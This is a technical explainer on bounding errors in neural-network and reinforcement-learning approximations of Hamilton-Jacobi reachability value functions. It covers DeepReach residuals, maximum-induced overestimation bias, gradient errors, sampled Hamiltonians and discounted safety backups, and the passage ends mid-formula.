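# Error bounds for learned Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, and why the maximum operator makes them hard to obtain

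## What a safety value function is and how a network learns it

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a method from control theory for finding the states from which a dynamical system can still avoid failure, such as an aircraft colliding with another or a car leaving a track. The method models the problem as a game between a controller and a disturbance. Solving the game gives a value function, whose sign at each state shows whether that state is safe. Engineers traditionally compute this function on a grid, which works for up to five or six state variables. More recently, they have also trained neural networks to approximate it for much larger systems. A trained network always has some error, so anyone relying on its safe set needs to know how large the error can be and in which direction.

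### The game and its value

Write the system as

ẋ = f(x, u, d)

where x is the state (a list of n numbers such as positions, headings and speeds), u is the control and d is the disturbance. Both inputs range over bounded sets. The disturbance can stand for wind, for another vehicle, or for whatever the model leaves out. The failure set holds the states that the system must never enter, and a safety margin l(x) encodes it: l is positive outside the failure set and zero or negative inside. The usual choice for l is the signed distance to the failure set.

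Now follow a trajectory for a time τ, the time-to-go, and record the lowest margin along the way. That number is positive exactly when the trajectory never touches the failure set. The value function is the lowest margin that results when the control maximises it and the disturbance minimises it:

V(τ, x) = inf (over disturbance strategies) sup (over control signals) min (over 0 ≤ s ≤ τ) of l(x(s))

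A disturbance strategy here is a rule that picks d using only the control's actions up to and including the present moment. This gives the disturbance a slight advantage, which suits a worst-case analysis. The backward reachable tube is the set of states with V(τ, x) ≤ 0, from which the disturbance can force a failure within time τ whatever the control does.

The definitions above count a value of zero as unsafe, but conventions vary between papers. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) mostly leaves out the disturbance and counts zero as safe. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) flips the sign, so a positive value means failure.

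A one-dimensional example is enough to show most of what can go wrong. Take ẋ = d with |d| ≤ 1, no control at all, and l(x) = 1 − |x|. The system fails when |x| reaches 1. The worst disturbance pushes the state away from the origin at full speed, so |x| grows by τ and

V(τ, x) = 1 − |x| − τ

The tube is every x with |x| ≥ 0.5 when half a unit of time remains, and the whole line when a full unit remains.

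### The equation behind the value

Nobody can search over all strategies directly. Dynamic programming replaces the search with a local condition. Split the horizon into a short first step δ and the rest. The lowest margin over the whole horizon is either the margin now or the lowest margin over the rest, whichever is smaller, so

V(τ + δ, x) ≈ min{ l(x), V(τ, x) + δ·H(x, ∇V) }

Here ∇V is the gradient of V with respect to the state, and H is the Hamiltonian:

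H(x, p) = max (over u) min (over d) of p · f(x, u, d)

With p = ∇V, this is the best rate of change of the value that the control can secure against the worst disturbance. Letting δ shrink to zero gives the variational inequality

max{ ∂V/∂τ − H(x, ∇V), V − l(x) } = 0, with V(0, x) = l(x)

Neither entry of the maximum can be positive, and at least one must be zero. If the worst moment of the trajectory is still ahead, V is below l and the first entry is zero, so the Hamiltonian alone determines how V changes. If the worst moment is now, V equals l and the second entry is zero. Many papers write the same equation in clock time t, as min{∂V/∂t + H, l − V} = 0. Substituting τ = T − t, where T is the end of the horizon, and changing the sign of both entries converts one form into the other.

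In the example, the worst-case disturbance d has the opposite sign to the slope p, so H(x, p) = −|p|. The slope of V in x is +1 or −1, so H = −1. The derivative in τ is also −1, so the first entry is zero, as it should be. This holds at every x except x = 0, where V has a sharp peak and therefore no slope.

### Kinks, and the notion of a viscosity solution

Peaks and creases like this one are normal in reachability. They appear wherever the best response switches, for instance where an evading aircraft does equally well by turning left or right. Wang and colleagues note that V is Lipschitz (its slope is bounded) when l is bounded and Lipschitz, so V has a gradient almost everywhere, but in general not everywhere.

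The obvious repair is to require the equation wherever V has a gradient and to ignore the remaining points. It fails, and it can fail dangerously. Consider a system with two states, ẋ = u with |u| ≤ 1 and ẏ = −1, and let the margin be l = y. The margin runs down at unit rate and the control can do nothing about it, so the true value is y − τ. Now take the function

W(τ, x, y) = y − min(τ, |x|)

W has the correct initial value, y at τ = 0, and never exceeds l. Where |x| > τ, it equals the true value. Where 0 < |x| < τ, its derivative in τ is zero and its Hamiltonian is |−1| − 1 = 0. So W satisfies the variational inequality at almost every point. But at x = 0, y = 0.5, with one unit of time to go, W is 0.5 even though the system is certain to fail after half a unit.

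The definition of a viscosity solution excludes such functions. V has no gradient at a kink, so the definition uses the derivatives of smooth functions that touch V there. If a smooth function touches V from above, the left side of the equation, evaluated with that function's derivatives, must be at most zero. If it touches from below, the left side must be at least zero. V is a viscosity solution if it meets both conditions at every point.

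The function 1 − |x| − τ passes the test at its peak. Any smooth function touching it from above there has slope p between −1 and 1 in x and slope −1 in τ, so −1 + |p| is never positive. No smooth function can touch the peak from below, so there is nothing to check on that side. The false solution W fails at x = 0, where the function φ = y touches it from above and gives 0 − (0 − 1) = 1, which is positive. Under standard assumptions, the value function is the only viscosity solution. This follows from the comparison principle, a theorem under which any function that passes the test from above stays at or below any function that passes the test from below, provided that they start in that order.

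### Why grids stop at five or six dimensions

A classical solver stores V at the nodes of a regular grid. At each step forward in τ, it estimates the gradient of V from neighbouring nodes, updates V, and then replaces V with l wherever V exceeds l. With a suitable scheme, the result converges to the viscosity solution as the grid spacing shrinks, so most experiments use grid solutions as ground truth.

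The number of grid nodes grows exponentially with the number of state variables. For a car with five state variables on a small race track, Wang and colleagues used a grid of 122 × 82 × 72 × 13 × 17 nodes, about 159 million. A sixth variable with 50 nodes would raise that to 8 billion, and a single copy of V in single precision would take about 32 gigabytes. A quadrotor model with 13 state variables at 50 nodes each would need around 10²² nodes. A finer grid also needs shorter time steps for numerical stability, so halving the spacing in five dimensions requires 32 times as many nodes and about twice as many steps. Wang and colleagues put the practical limit at six dimensions on standard hardware.

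### Two ways to learn the value

Bansal and Tomlin (2020), in *DeepReach*, represented V with a neural network instead of a grid. The network takes a state and a time and returns a number Vθ, where θ stands for its weights. Automatic differentiation supplies the derivatives of Vθ, which go into the variational inequality. The residual is the amount by which the left side differs from zero. Training samples random states and times and reduces the average absolute residual, together with a penalty for deviating from V = l at the end of the horizon. The penalty matters because a constant below the minimum of l has zero residual everywhere. Training begins at the end of the horizon, where V is known, and works backwards in time. Since the residual depends on gradients, Bansal and Tomlin used sine activations; networks with the common piecewise-linear ReLU activation did much worse.

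Bansal and Tomlin's main test was Air3D, a pursuit between two vehicles in three relative coordinates, for which a nearly analytic solution exists. After about 16 hours of training on one GPU, the mean squared error against a grid solution was 1.01 × 10⁻⁴, which is a typical error of 0.01 metres in a problem with a collision radius of 0.25 metres. The learned tube differed from the true one by 0.43% in volume, a figure that combines unsafe states outside the learned tube with safe states inside it. They then solved a nine-dimensional game with three vehicles and found states from which the pursuer can force the two evaders to collide with each other. Analysing the vehicles in pairs misses these states. No grid solution exists to check the nine-dimensional result against. They wrote that prediction errors are inevitable and make theoretical guarantees hard to give.

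Most later variants keep the residual but change other parts of the method. One sets Vθ = l + τ·N(τ, x), where N is the network's output, so the value at τ = 0 is correct for any weights. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (Feng, Qiu and Bansal, 2025) adds approximate labels from model predictive control. The method simulates many control sequences from a sampled state, keeps the best, and uses its lowest margin as a target for the network. *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (Li, Verma and colleagues, 2026) covers systems whose Hamiltonian has no closed formula by solving the max-min in the Hamiltonian numerically during training. Its tests range from 2 to 50 dimensions.

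Feng and colleagues wanted labels because training on the residual alone sometimes ended with a low loss and a value far from the true one. The function W above suggests one way this can happen. Rounding off its creases, at x = 0 and at |x| = τ, over thin strips gives a smooth function whose residual is large only inside those strips. Random samples rarely land there, and the average residual can be made arbitrarily small while the value remains wrong by τ.

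Reinforcement learning reaches the value by another route, from simulated steps rather than derivatives. In discrete time, without a disturbance and over an infinite horizon, the value satisfies the safety Bellman equation

V(x) = min{ l(x), max (over u) of V(next state) }

which is the dynamic-programming step from before with a simulated transition in place of the Hamiltonian. The learner tries a control, observes the margin and the next state, and moves its estimate towards the right-hand side. This update is the safety Bellman backup. In practice learners usually discount it so that repeated backups converge. Storing a value Q(x, u) for each pair of state and control lets the learner pick the best control without a model, so the method works on a black-box simulator.

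Ganai and colleagues tabulate seven model-free methods, some with state spaces above 70 dimensions, and none of them handles an adversarial disturbance. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) does, using a discrete-time backup that includes both the control and the disturbance. Its benchmarks have up to 80 dimensions, but the method is for systems in which control and disturbance enter the dynamics linearly.

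### What a certificate must show

At every time-to-go, the learned unsafe set {Vθ ≤ 0} must contain the true tube {V ≤ 0}. Equivalently, there must be no false-safe states, where V ≤ 0 but Vθ > 0. Having Vθ ≤ V everywhere is sufficient but not necessary, since only the signs matter. Alternatively, if |Vθ − V| ≤ ε at every state and time, then every state with Vθ > ε is safe. An average error, however small, guarantees neither Vθ ≤ V everywhere nor a uniform bound on |Vθ − V|.

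The two kinds of mistake have very different consequences. When a safe state lies inside the learned tube, the system loses some performance by avoiding it or braking unnecessarily. A false-safe state can lead to a collision. The usual way of deploying a value function increases this risk. A least-restrictive safety filter leaves the ordinary controller in charge until the state reaches the boundary of the tube, then takes over. A controller that pushes hard for performance will therefore keep bringing the system to the boundary, where a small error in Vθ can flip its sign.

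Standard training does not account for this difference. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) points out that the DeepReach loss penalises residuals of either sign equally, so false-safe states can be as common as needless alarms. The terminology for these errors can also mislead, because Givens and colleagues call a false-safe state a false negative, while Feng and colleagues call it a false positive.

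A function that is negative everywhere satisfies containment, so a claim of certification also needs to include how much of the state space remains usable. Containment guarantees only that, from each remaining state, some control keeps the system safe. A filter, however, takes its control from the gradient of Vθ, which can be poor even when Vθ is close to V in value.

All of this assumes that the sign of V shows who wins the game. The level set theorems justify that assumption, but Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues (2026) found in *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* that well-known versions of the theorems omit conditions. For V ≤ 0 to mean unsafe and V > 0 to mean safe, the velocities that the disturbance can produce must form a convex set for each state and control, and the set of failing trajectories must be closed. In avoid tasks, the second condition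 holds if the failure set is closed.

Their counterexample to the older avoidance theorem is the system ẋ₁ = u + d, ẋ₂ = 1, where u can be anything in [−1, 1], d can only be −1 or +1, and the failure set is the single point (0, 0). Suppose the state starts at (0, −1) with one unit of time left. Its value is zero because the disturbance can switch fast enough to bring the state arbitrarily close to the origin. But the disturbance cannot make the state hit the origin. Since d is never zero, it must at some point have pushed more in one direction than the other, and the control can stay at zero until then and push in that same direction until the end. So (0, −1) is safe and the origin is unsafe, even though both have a value of zero.

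Hirsch and colleagues say that practitioners need not worry about this immediately, and their proof supports that for avoidance problems. The step from V > 0 to "safe" follows from the definition of the value, and only the converse requires convexity. A certificate that treats states of value zero as unsafe therefore excludes at most a few safe states. The problem is more serious for goal-reaching. With a closed target, the controller cannot force a win from some states of value zero that were winning according to an earlier theorem.

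The one-dimensional example meets both conditions, so its tube is exactly |x| ≥ 1 − τ. Suppose a network has learned V with a constant error of +0.1, so that Vθ = 1.1 − |x| − τ. With half a unit of time to go, the learned tube starts at |x| = 0.6 instead of 0.5. A state at x = 0.55 has a learned value of +0.05, but the disturbance can carry it to failure in 0.45 units of time. The states classified as safe cover a length of 1.2, and one sixth of that length is unsafe. With an error of −0.1, the learned tube starts at |x| = 0.4, and the only misclassified states are safe ones with |x| between 0.4 and 0.5.

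An error of 0.1 in value moves the boundary by 0.1 in x here, because V has slope 1. In general, the boundary moves by roughly the error divided by the slope of V near its zero level. If we replace l with (1 − |x|)/10, which describes the same failure set, an error of +0.1 moves the boundary by a full unit. With half a unit of time to go, every state that has not already failed would then count as safe. We therefore cannot tell much about the tube from a bound on the value error unless we also know how steep V is where it crosses zero.

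## Where maxima enter, and what each does to an error

Maxima and minima appear throughout the definition of the value function and the equation it solves, and they are part of the reason the error in a learned value function can be hard to bound. But "the maximum" can refer to three different operations, and each affects the error differently.

The maximum over inputs represents the control's choice. It appears in the Hamiltonian as max over u of min over d of p · f(x, u, d), and in the reinforcement learning backup as the best value among the states the control can reach next.

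The value is an extremum over time, so it measures the worst moment of a trajectory. The extremum is a minimum here, but a maximum under the opposite sign convention, which Ganai and colleagues use. The safety Bellman backup reduces this extremum to a comparison between two numbers, the current margin and the best next value.

The maximum over states enters through the guarantee, since a uniform bound limits the largest value of |Vθ − V| over all states and times in the domain. The training algorithm does not have to compute this maximum, but establishing the guarantee requires bounding it.

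### A maximum does not enlarge a uniform error

Let a(u) and b(u) be two functions of the input, such as the true and the learned value of the state that u leads to. Let u* be the input at which a is largest. Then

max a − max b ≤ a(u*) − b(u*) ≤ max |a − b|

The first step holds because max b is at least b(u*). Exchanging a and b gives the same limit on max b − max a, so

|max a − max b| ≤ max |a − b|

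An operation with this property is called non-expansive. The minimum has it too, since min a = −max(−a). If a has no largest value, the argument works with an input at which a is arbitrarily close to its supremum.

The value function is an infimum over disturbance strategies of a supremum over controls of a minimum over time. The inequality applies to each of these operations in turn, so none of them increases the error. Suppose a robot estimates its margin l from camera images with an error of at most 0.05 at every state. Solving the game exactly with that estimate gives a value that is wrong by at most 0.05, whatever the horizon. If the value were instead the sum of the margins at 100 time steps, it could be wrong by 5. Errors in l therefore do less harm when the value is an extremum over time than when it is a sum.

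For the Hamiltonian, take two gradients p and q and let F be the greatest speed |f(x, u, d)| at x. The inequality gives

|H(x, p) − H(x, q)| ≤ F · |p − q|

so a uniform bound on the gradient error yields a uniform bound on the Hamiltonian error. Hofgard (2024), in *Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, proved a result of this kind. If the true value function is smooth enough, then for every ε some network has a worst-case training loss of at most Cε, and the constant C depends only on the dynamics.

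In the discrete-time backup, two value functions that differ by at most ε before a step differ by at most ε after it. But a learner also makes a new fitting error at each step. Because the undiscounted backup is not a contraction, earlier errors need not shrink, and the bound after N steps is N times the fitting error per step. With a horizon of one second, steps of 0.01 seconds and a fitting error of 0.001 per step, the bound is 0.1, which may be too large to be useful.

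A uniform bound on the error in a maximum's inputs gives a uniform bound on the error in its output, so the maximum does not make errors impossible to bound. However, training rarely provides a uniform bound on the input error.

### Training controls an average

Suppose a learned value is wrong by 0.5 on 0.1% of the domain and exact elsewhere. The mean squared error is 0.25 × 0.001 = 0.00025. Bansal and Tomlin reported 0.000101 on Air3D. An error of 0.5 on 0.04% of the domain would produce that figure by itself, and 0.5 metres is twice the collision radius in that problem. The average cannot rule out such an error, though nothing suggests that their network had one.

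A maximum over inputs can also spread a rare error. Suppose there are a thousand present states, and the control can move from each of them to any of the same thousand next states. Every next state has a true value of zero, and the learned function is correct at all but one, where its value is 0.5. Its mean squared error over the next states is 0.00025. The maximising control leads from every present state to the one wrong state. If the present margins are all above 0.5, the backup assigns 0.5 to all thousand present states, and their mean squared error is 0.25. The greatest error is still 0.5, as the inequality requires, but the mean squared error has grown a thousandfold and every present state is now false-safe. If the backup averaged over the next states instead, the error at each present state would be only 0.0005.

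Koller and Parr (2000), in *Policy Iteration for Factored MDPs*, give a small example in which a maximum is taken over a fit that is good on average. Four states lie in a row, the middle two carry a reward, and the two actions move left or right with a 10% chance of going the wrong way. The best policy moves towards the middle. Koller and Parr took the policy that always moves right and fitted a parabola to its value, weighting each state by how often that policy visits it. The rightmost state had a weight of 0.889 and the leftmost 0.001. The fitted value was higher at the leftmost state than at its neighbour, so the policy that maximised over the fitted values always moved left. By symmetry, the next policy always moved right, and the procedure alternated between the two policies forever. With equal weights on all four states, it reached the best policy in two rounds. Koller and Parr also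 note that the known error bounds for such methods depend on the largest residual over all states.

Weighting by visits is especially awkward in safety problems, because data from a competent controller contains few states close to failure.

One response is to train on the largest error instead of the average. Hofgard took the network that Bansal and Tomlin had trained on Air3D and found that it was least accurate when the two vehicles faced each other. He then fine-tuned it to minimize the largest residual among 65,000 sampled points. About five minutes of fine-tuning noticeably reduced the largest value error that remained after some 16 hours of training on the average. The result comes from a single three-dimensional problem, but it suggests that the choice of loss matters.

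Even so, the largest residual in a sample is a lower bound on the largest residual anywhere, and the gap widens with dimension. In nine dimensions, a region that spans a fifth of the range of every coordinate occupies 0.2⁹ of the volume, or about one part in two million. A uniform sample of 65,000 points misses it 97% of the time.

Learning sets instead of values does not avoid the problem either. In *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Zhang (2026) use recorded data to learn a shrinking sequence of sets, where the first contains states that can stay safe for one step, the second for two steps, and so on. At each stage, a network estimates the probability that the recorded behaviour leads from a state into the previous set without a violation. The method drops states whose estimate falls below a threshold, unless the recordings show that they stayed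 safe for long enough. Because the estimate averages over actions, the recursion needs no maximum over inputs. They prove that, for deterministic systems, the learned sets contain no false-safe states if any overestimate of the probability is smaller than the threshold at every stage and every state in the previous set. The guarantee therefore still depends on the maximum overestimate over states.

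### Maximising over noisy estimates

Suppose the control chooses among ten inputs that are equally good, and the learned value of each has an independent normal error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The average of the ten errors has mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.32σ, because positive and negative errors mostly cancel. The largest of the ten has a mean of 1.54σ. *Cross Learning in Deep Q-Networks* (2020) gives the integral from which this number follows. For n normal errors with density φ and distribution function Φ it becomes

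E[max] = σ ∫ z · n · φ(z) · Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ dz

The bias grows with the number of inputs, while the average improves:

| Number of inputs | Mean of the largest error (normal, standard deviation σ) | Mean of the largest error (uniform on [−ε, ε]) | Standard deviation of the average error (normal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ | 0.33ε | 0.71σ |
| 5 | 1.16σ | 0.67ε | 0.45σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 0.82ε | 0.32σ |
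| 100 | 2.51σ | 0.98ε | 0.10σ |

The column for uniform errors uses a formula from *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning* (Thrun and Schwartz, 1993), a paper on Q-learning. Q-learning stores a value for each pair of state and action and updates it towards the reward plus the discounted maximum of the values at the next state. With n equally good actions, the maximum is too high by ε(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average, before discounting. This bias is always less than ε, which is consistent with the non-expansiveness inequality. It disappears when the gap between the best action's value and the others is too large for the errors to change which action ranks highest.

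In most of reinforcement learning, an inflated value matters because it can lead to a worse policy. In a safety problem, it also makes unsafe states look safe. For a state whose true value is −0.05, with ten equally good controls and σ = 0.05, the maximum of the learned values averages +0.027 and is positive 82% of the time. The learned value of a single control would be positive 16% of the time, and the average over the ten would be positive less than 0.1% of the time.

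Near-ties are common in reachability. The control has little effect on the next state in a time step of 0.01 seconds, so all the reachable next states have similar true values. However, a smooth network makes similar errors at neighbouring states, and positively correlated errors produce less bias than independent ones. *ADDQ* (2025) objects more generally that explanations of overestimation usually assume independence, although the estimates inside a Q-learning maximum clearly depend on one another.

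*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) proves a lower bound on the overestimate without assuming independent errors. If m actions have the same true value, their errors sum to zero, and the mean squared error is C, then the maximum is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). With ten actions and C = σ², the bound is σ/3, reached when nine errors equal +σ/3 and the tenth equals −3σ. The bound falls as m grows only because it is set by such lopsided errors. In the paper's simulations with independent errors, the bias rose with the number of actions.

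The bias does not require random noise either, so a deterministic simulator does not protect a safety learner from it. Van Hasselt and colleagues fitted a polynomial for each of ten actions to exact samples of the true value, leaving out different sample points for different actions. The maximum of the ten curves was above the true value almost everywhere. A more flexible polynomial matched the samples better but overestimated more between them. In Atari games, which are deterministic, they found that the standard deep Q-network consistently overestimated the value of its own policy, and in some games its score fell as the overestimation began.

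Repeated backups feed the inflated values into further maxima. *A Discrete-Time Switching System Analysis of Q-learning* (2021) shows that errors that start with mean zero never have a negative mean afterwards, and it warns that each pass through the maximum may amplify the overestimate. The mean can rise without violating the inequality, which limits the greatest error. In an experiment in *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025), noise with mean zero made Q-learning settle above the optimal values, while an update that averaged over actions was hardly affected. More data reduces the overestimate, but slowly. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constructs a problem in which two actions at one state are enough to keep the expected maximum of the noise strictly positive, which slows the convergence of Q-learning.

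Two features of the safety backup counteract overestimation. The backup takes the smaller of the margin l(x) and the next value, so an overestimated next value cannot raise the result above l(x). Minimising over disturbances also introduces a downward bias when the estimates are noisy. With ten controls, ten disturbances for each control, and an independent error for each of the hundred pairs, the median of the max-min is about 0.72σ too low. But the model-free methods that Ganai and colleagues tabulate have no such disturbance, so only the cap at l(x) limits their overestimation.

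The usual remedy is Double Q-learning, which selects the action with one set of estimates and evaluates it with another. If the two sets have independent errors, the evaluation has no upward bias in the example above, and the state with true value −0.05 looks safe 16% of the time instead of 82%. Van Hasselt and colleagues' version for deep networks uses an older copy of the same network as the second set. This brought the value estimates on Atari games much closer to the true values, but some bias remains because the copies are related. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the mitigation as partial.

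Another approach takes the lowest of several networks' estimates for each action before maximising over actions. Wang and Zhang use the lower of two when they score actions. For ten equally good actions and independent normal errors, the median bias falls from 1.50σ with one network to 0.65σ with two and roughly zero with four, and more networks would push it below zero. *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) tunes the bias by changing the number of networks, and finds that the result also depends on the environment. Networks trained on the same data share some of their errors, so the real reduction is likely to be smaller. None of these methods yields a certificate, because shifting the typical error downward does not bound the worst error.

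### A small value error can hide a large gradient error

A bound on the value error does not limit the error in the gradient, from which a safety filter takes its control.

Consider ẋ = u with |u| ≤ 1 and failure at x ≤ 0, with margin l = x. The control can always move away from failure, so V = x for every horizon, and the best control is u = +1. Now add a fine ripple:

Vθ = x + 0.01 · sin(1000x)

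The value error never exceeds 0.01, but the slope of Vθ is 1 + 10 · cos(1000x), which ranges from −9 to 11. The slope is negative at 47% of states, and there a controller that follows the gradient steers the system towards failure. The learned Hamiltonian |p| reaches 11, while the true Hamiltonian is 1.

The wrong commands do little damage here, because the state moves only a few thousandths before it reaches the next crest of the ripple and stays there. A vehicle with momentum may not recover if it accelerates when it should brake.

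The maximising input can also jump when the gradient is only slightly wrong. If an evading aircraft does almost equally well by turning left or right, a tiny gradient error can switch its command from one extreme to the other. The wrong input does little harm, though, unless the gradient error is large. Let p be the true gradient, q the learned gradient, and u_q the control that is best under q. Applying the bound F · |p − q| once to go from p to q and once to return shows that u_q guarantees a rate of change of the true value no worse than H(x, p) − 2F · |p − q|.

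*Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2022) measured a similar gap in networks trained to imitate a given controller. It computed the worst-case error and the error's Lipschitz constant (its steepest slope). The slope was generally orders of magnitude too large to prove that the system converges to its target, even where the worst-case error was small enough. These networks represent controllers, not value functions, but they show that the problem is not confined to artificial ripples.

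### The inner maximum in closed form

For many mechanical systems, the max-min in the Hamiltonian needs no search. The dynamics are control-affine if the inputs enter linearly:

f(x, u, d) = f₀(x) + Σ gᵢ(x) · uᵢ + Σ kⱼ(x) · dⱼ

Suppose each input has its own range, |uᵢ| ≤ rᵢ and |dⱼ| ≤ sⱼ. (If a range is not centred on zero, its centre can go into f₀.) The product p · f is then a sum of separate terms, and each input controls only its own. The control makes its term as large as possible by taking uᵢ = +rᵢ when p · gᵢ is positive and −rᵢ when it is negative. The disturbance does the reverse. This gives

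H(x, p) = p · f₀ + Σ rᵢ · |p · gᵢ| − Σ sⱼ · |p · kⱼ|

In Air3D, the evader's turning rate ω_e is the control and the pursuer's turning rate ω_p is the disturbance, both limited to ω̄. The evader's rate multiplies p₁x₂ − p₂x₁ − p₃ and the pursuer's multiplies p₃, so the Hamiltonian is

H = p₁(−v_e + v_p cos x₃) + p₂ v_p sin x₃ + ω̄ · |p₁x₂ − p₂x₁ − p₃| − ω̄ · |p₃|

Anyone implementing this should rederive the signs, because the formula Bansal and Tomlin print has the last two signs reversed and lacks an absolute value around p₃. Hofgard repeats these mistakes and adds an index error. With the reversed signs, the formula describes an evader that seeks the collision. Bansal and Tomlin's results agree with a grid solver, so the mistake probably affects only the printed formula.

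The closed form removes the error in finding the best input for a given gradient, but errors in the gradient still affect the Hamiltonian. The absolute values also bring back the upward bias. If the true p · gᵢ is zero and its learned value has a normal error with mean zero and standard deviation s, the learned |p · gᵢ| averages 0.80s instead of zero. Control terms therefore raise the Hamiltonian on average, and disturbance terms lower it.

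The linear structure still helps when the equations are hidden inside a simulator. In *Reachability Analysis for Black-Box Dynamical Systems*, Chilakamarri, Feng and Bansal (2024) point out that the best control lies at a corner of the box, so it is enough to simulate one short step for each corner. With m inputs there are 2ᵐ corners, but they need only m + 1 simulations, which for twelve inputs is 13 instead of 4,096. They simulate a nominal control, then change one input at a time. The sign of the change in p · ẋ shows which end of its range that input should take.

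### Sampled inputs, and the side on which they err

If the inputs enter nonlinearly, the best control may lie anywhere in the box. For this case, Chilakamarri and colleagues draw random controls, simulate a step with each and keep the largest p · ẋ. On a bicycle model, they used 10,000 controls for each of 500,000 pairs of state and gradient, then trained a small network to predict the result. The bicycle has two inputs, so if the best control is at a corner, about 100 of 10,000 uniform samples fall within a tenth of each input's range from it. With twelve inputs, the expected number is 10⁻⁸.

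The largest value in a sample cannot exceed the true maximum. Missing the best control therefore makes the Hamiltonian too low, which makes the value too low and the unsafe set too large. Chilakamarri and colleagues use this to argue that checking only the corners gives a conservative tube even for systems that are not control-affine. (The argument covers the search itself. A network trained to predict the sampled maximum can err in either direction.)

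They consider systems without a disturbance. When there is one, sampling it produces the opposite error, because the smallest sampled value cannot lie below the true minimum. Missing the worst disturbance makes the Hamiltonian too high and can create false-safe states.

Adding a weak control to the earlier one-dimensional example shows both effects. Let ẋ = u + d with |u| ≤ 0.5, |d| ≤ 1 and l = 1 − |x|. The disturbance bound exceeds the control bound by 0.5, so H = −0.5 · |p| and V = 1 − |x| − 0.5τ. With one unit of time to go, the unsafe states are those with |x| ≥ 0.5. If the sampled controls reach only ±0.3, the computed value is 1 − |x| − 0.7τ and the unsafe set starts at |x| = 0.3, which causes unnecessary alarms. If the sampled disturbances reach only ±0.8, the computed value is 1 − |x| − 0.3τ and the unsafe set starts at |x| = 0.7, so every state with |x| between 0.5 and 0.7 is false-safe.

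A Lipschitz constant can repair this. Suppose every possible disturbance lies within a distance h of some sample, and p · f changes by at most L per unit change in d. The true minimum is then at most L · h below the sampled one. Subtracting this amount gives

Ĥ(x, p) = max (over sampled u) min (over sampled d) of p · f(x, u, d) − L · h ≤ H(x, p)

The controls need no correction, since leaving some out can only lower the result. By the comparison principle, solving the variational inequality exactly with Ĥ gives a value at or below the true one. In the example, every disturbance is within 0.2 of one of the samples −0.8, −0.4, 0, 0.4 and 0.8. With L = |p|, the corrected minimum is −0.8 · |p| − 0.2 · |p| = −|p|, which equals the true minimum.

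The number of sample points grows quickly with the number of disturbance coordinates, since ten points per coordinate means a million points for six coordinates. The correction also requires a valid L. In the Hamiltonian, L comes from the known dynamics and the current gradient. In a discrete-time backup, L must also account for how fast the learned value changes between possible next states, which requires a bound on the network's slope.

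Grover, Křetínský and colleagues (2020) faced the same requirement in *Anytime Guarantees for Reachability in Uncountable Markov Decision Processes*, which covers random systems with continuous states and actions. Their algorithm gives upper and lower bounds that converge to the true probability of reaching a target, but only if someone supplies a Lipschitz constant for the value function. They observe that methods which assume such a constant exists, without knowing it, can guarantee convergence in the limit but cannot bound the error at any given moment.

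In practice, people sometimes assume a value for the Lipschitz constant. *A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis* (2021) samples initial states instead of inputs and pads the resulting set by a small distance to cover what lies between the samples. For a system under a neural controller, 1,400 samples and a padding of 0.02 are enough to cover the reachable set with probability above 0.9999. This result assumes a Lipschitz constant of 1, on the grounds that the controlled system is stable. The paper notes that a formal method could compute a bound instead.

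Many learning methods replace sampling with an optimiser or a second network. The max-min solver of Li and colleagues searches for both the control and the disturbance during training. Actor-critic methods, which *CrossSafe* (2026) mentions for continuous actions, train a network to propose the control. A suboptimal control gives a value at or below the maximum, so the error makes the safety estimate conservative. If a second network chooses the disturbance and misses the worst case, the error makes the estimate too optimistic, and this can happen even when the training loss is low.

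## Discounting, and what it costs

The undiscounted safety backup is not a contraction, so repeating it may not lead to the true value function. Most reinforcement learning methods therefore add a discount. The discount changes the function they converge to, and the most common version makes some unsafe states look safe.

### The undiscounted backup has too many solutions

Write B for the undiscounted infinite-horizon backup, and x⁺ for the state one time step after x under the control u. Then

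B[V](x) = min{ l(x), max (over u) of V(x⁺) }

The true value is a fixed point of B, meaning that B leaves it unchanged. As with the DeepReach residual, any constant c at or below the minimum of l is also a fixed point, because min{l(x), c} = c. If l never falls below −2, the constants −2, −10 and −1,000 all have zero residual at every state. A learner that reaches one of them has no residual left to reduce, however large its value error. The constants −2 and −10 are 8 apart both before and after applying B, so B is not a contraction.

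In *A Forward Reachability Perspective on Control Barrier Functions and Discount Factors*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2023) note the same problem in continuous time, where the undiscounted infinite-horizon equation can have several solutions, some of them discontinuous.

The false solutions at least err on the safe side. Suppose W = B[W]. Then W is at or below l everywhere, and from every state some control leads to a next state where W is no lower. Following those controls from x₀ gives

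W(x₀) ≤ W(x₁) ≤ … ≤ W(x_k) ≤ l(x_k) for every k

So W(x₀) is at most the lowest margin on this trajectory. The best control does no worse, so the true value is at least that margin. Every exact fixed point is therefore at or below the true value, which means it has no false-safe states.

A small residual removes this protection. If W exceeds B[W] by up to δ, every link in the chain can add another δ, which makes kδ after k steps, plus one δ for the final comparison with l. Consider a trolley that rolls one metre per time step towards a wall and cannot brake. Let x be its distance from the wall in metres, and let the margin be −1 at the wall and +1 elsewhere. The trolley always crashes, so the true value is −1 everywhere. Now take

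W(x) = −1 + δx, capped at 1

Moving one step closer to the wall lowers W by δ, so its residual is at most δ. With δ = 0.01, W is positive at every distance above 100 metres. From 200 metres on, the value error is 2, which is the full range of the margin.

### Mixing in the present margin

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, proposed the backup

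T[V](x) = (1 − γ) · l(x) + γ · min{ l(x), max (over u) of V(x⁺) }

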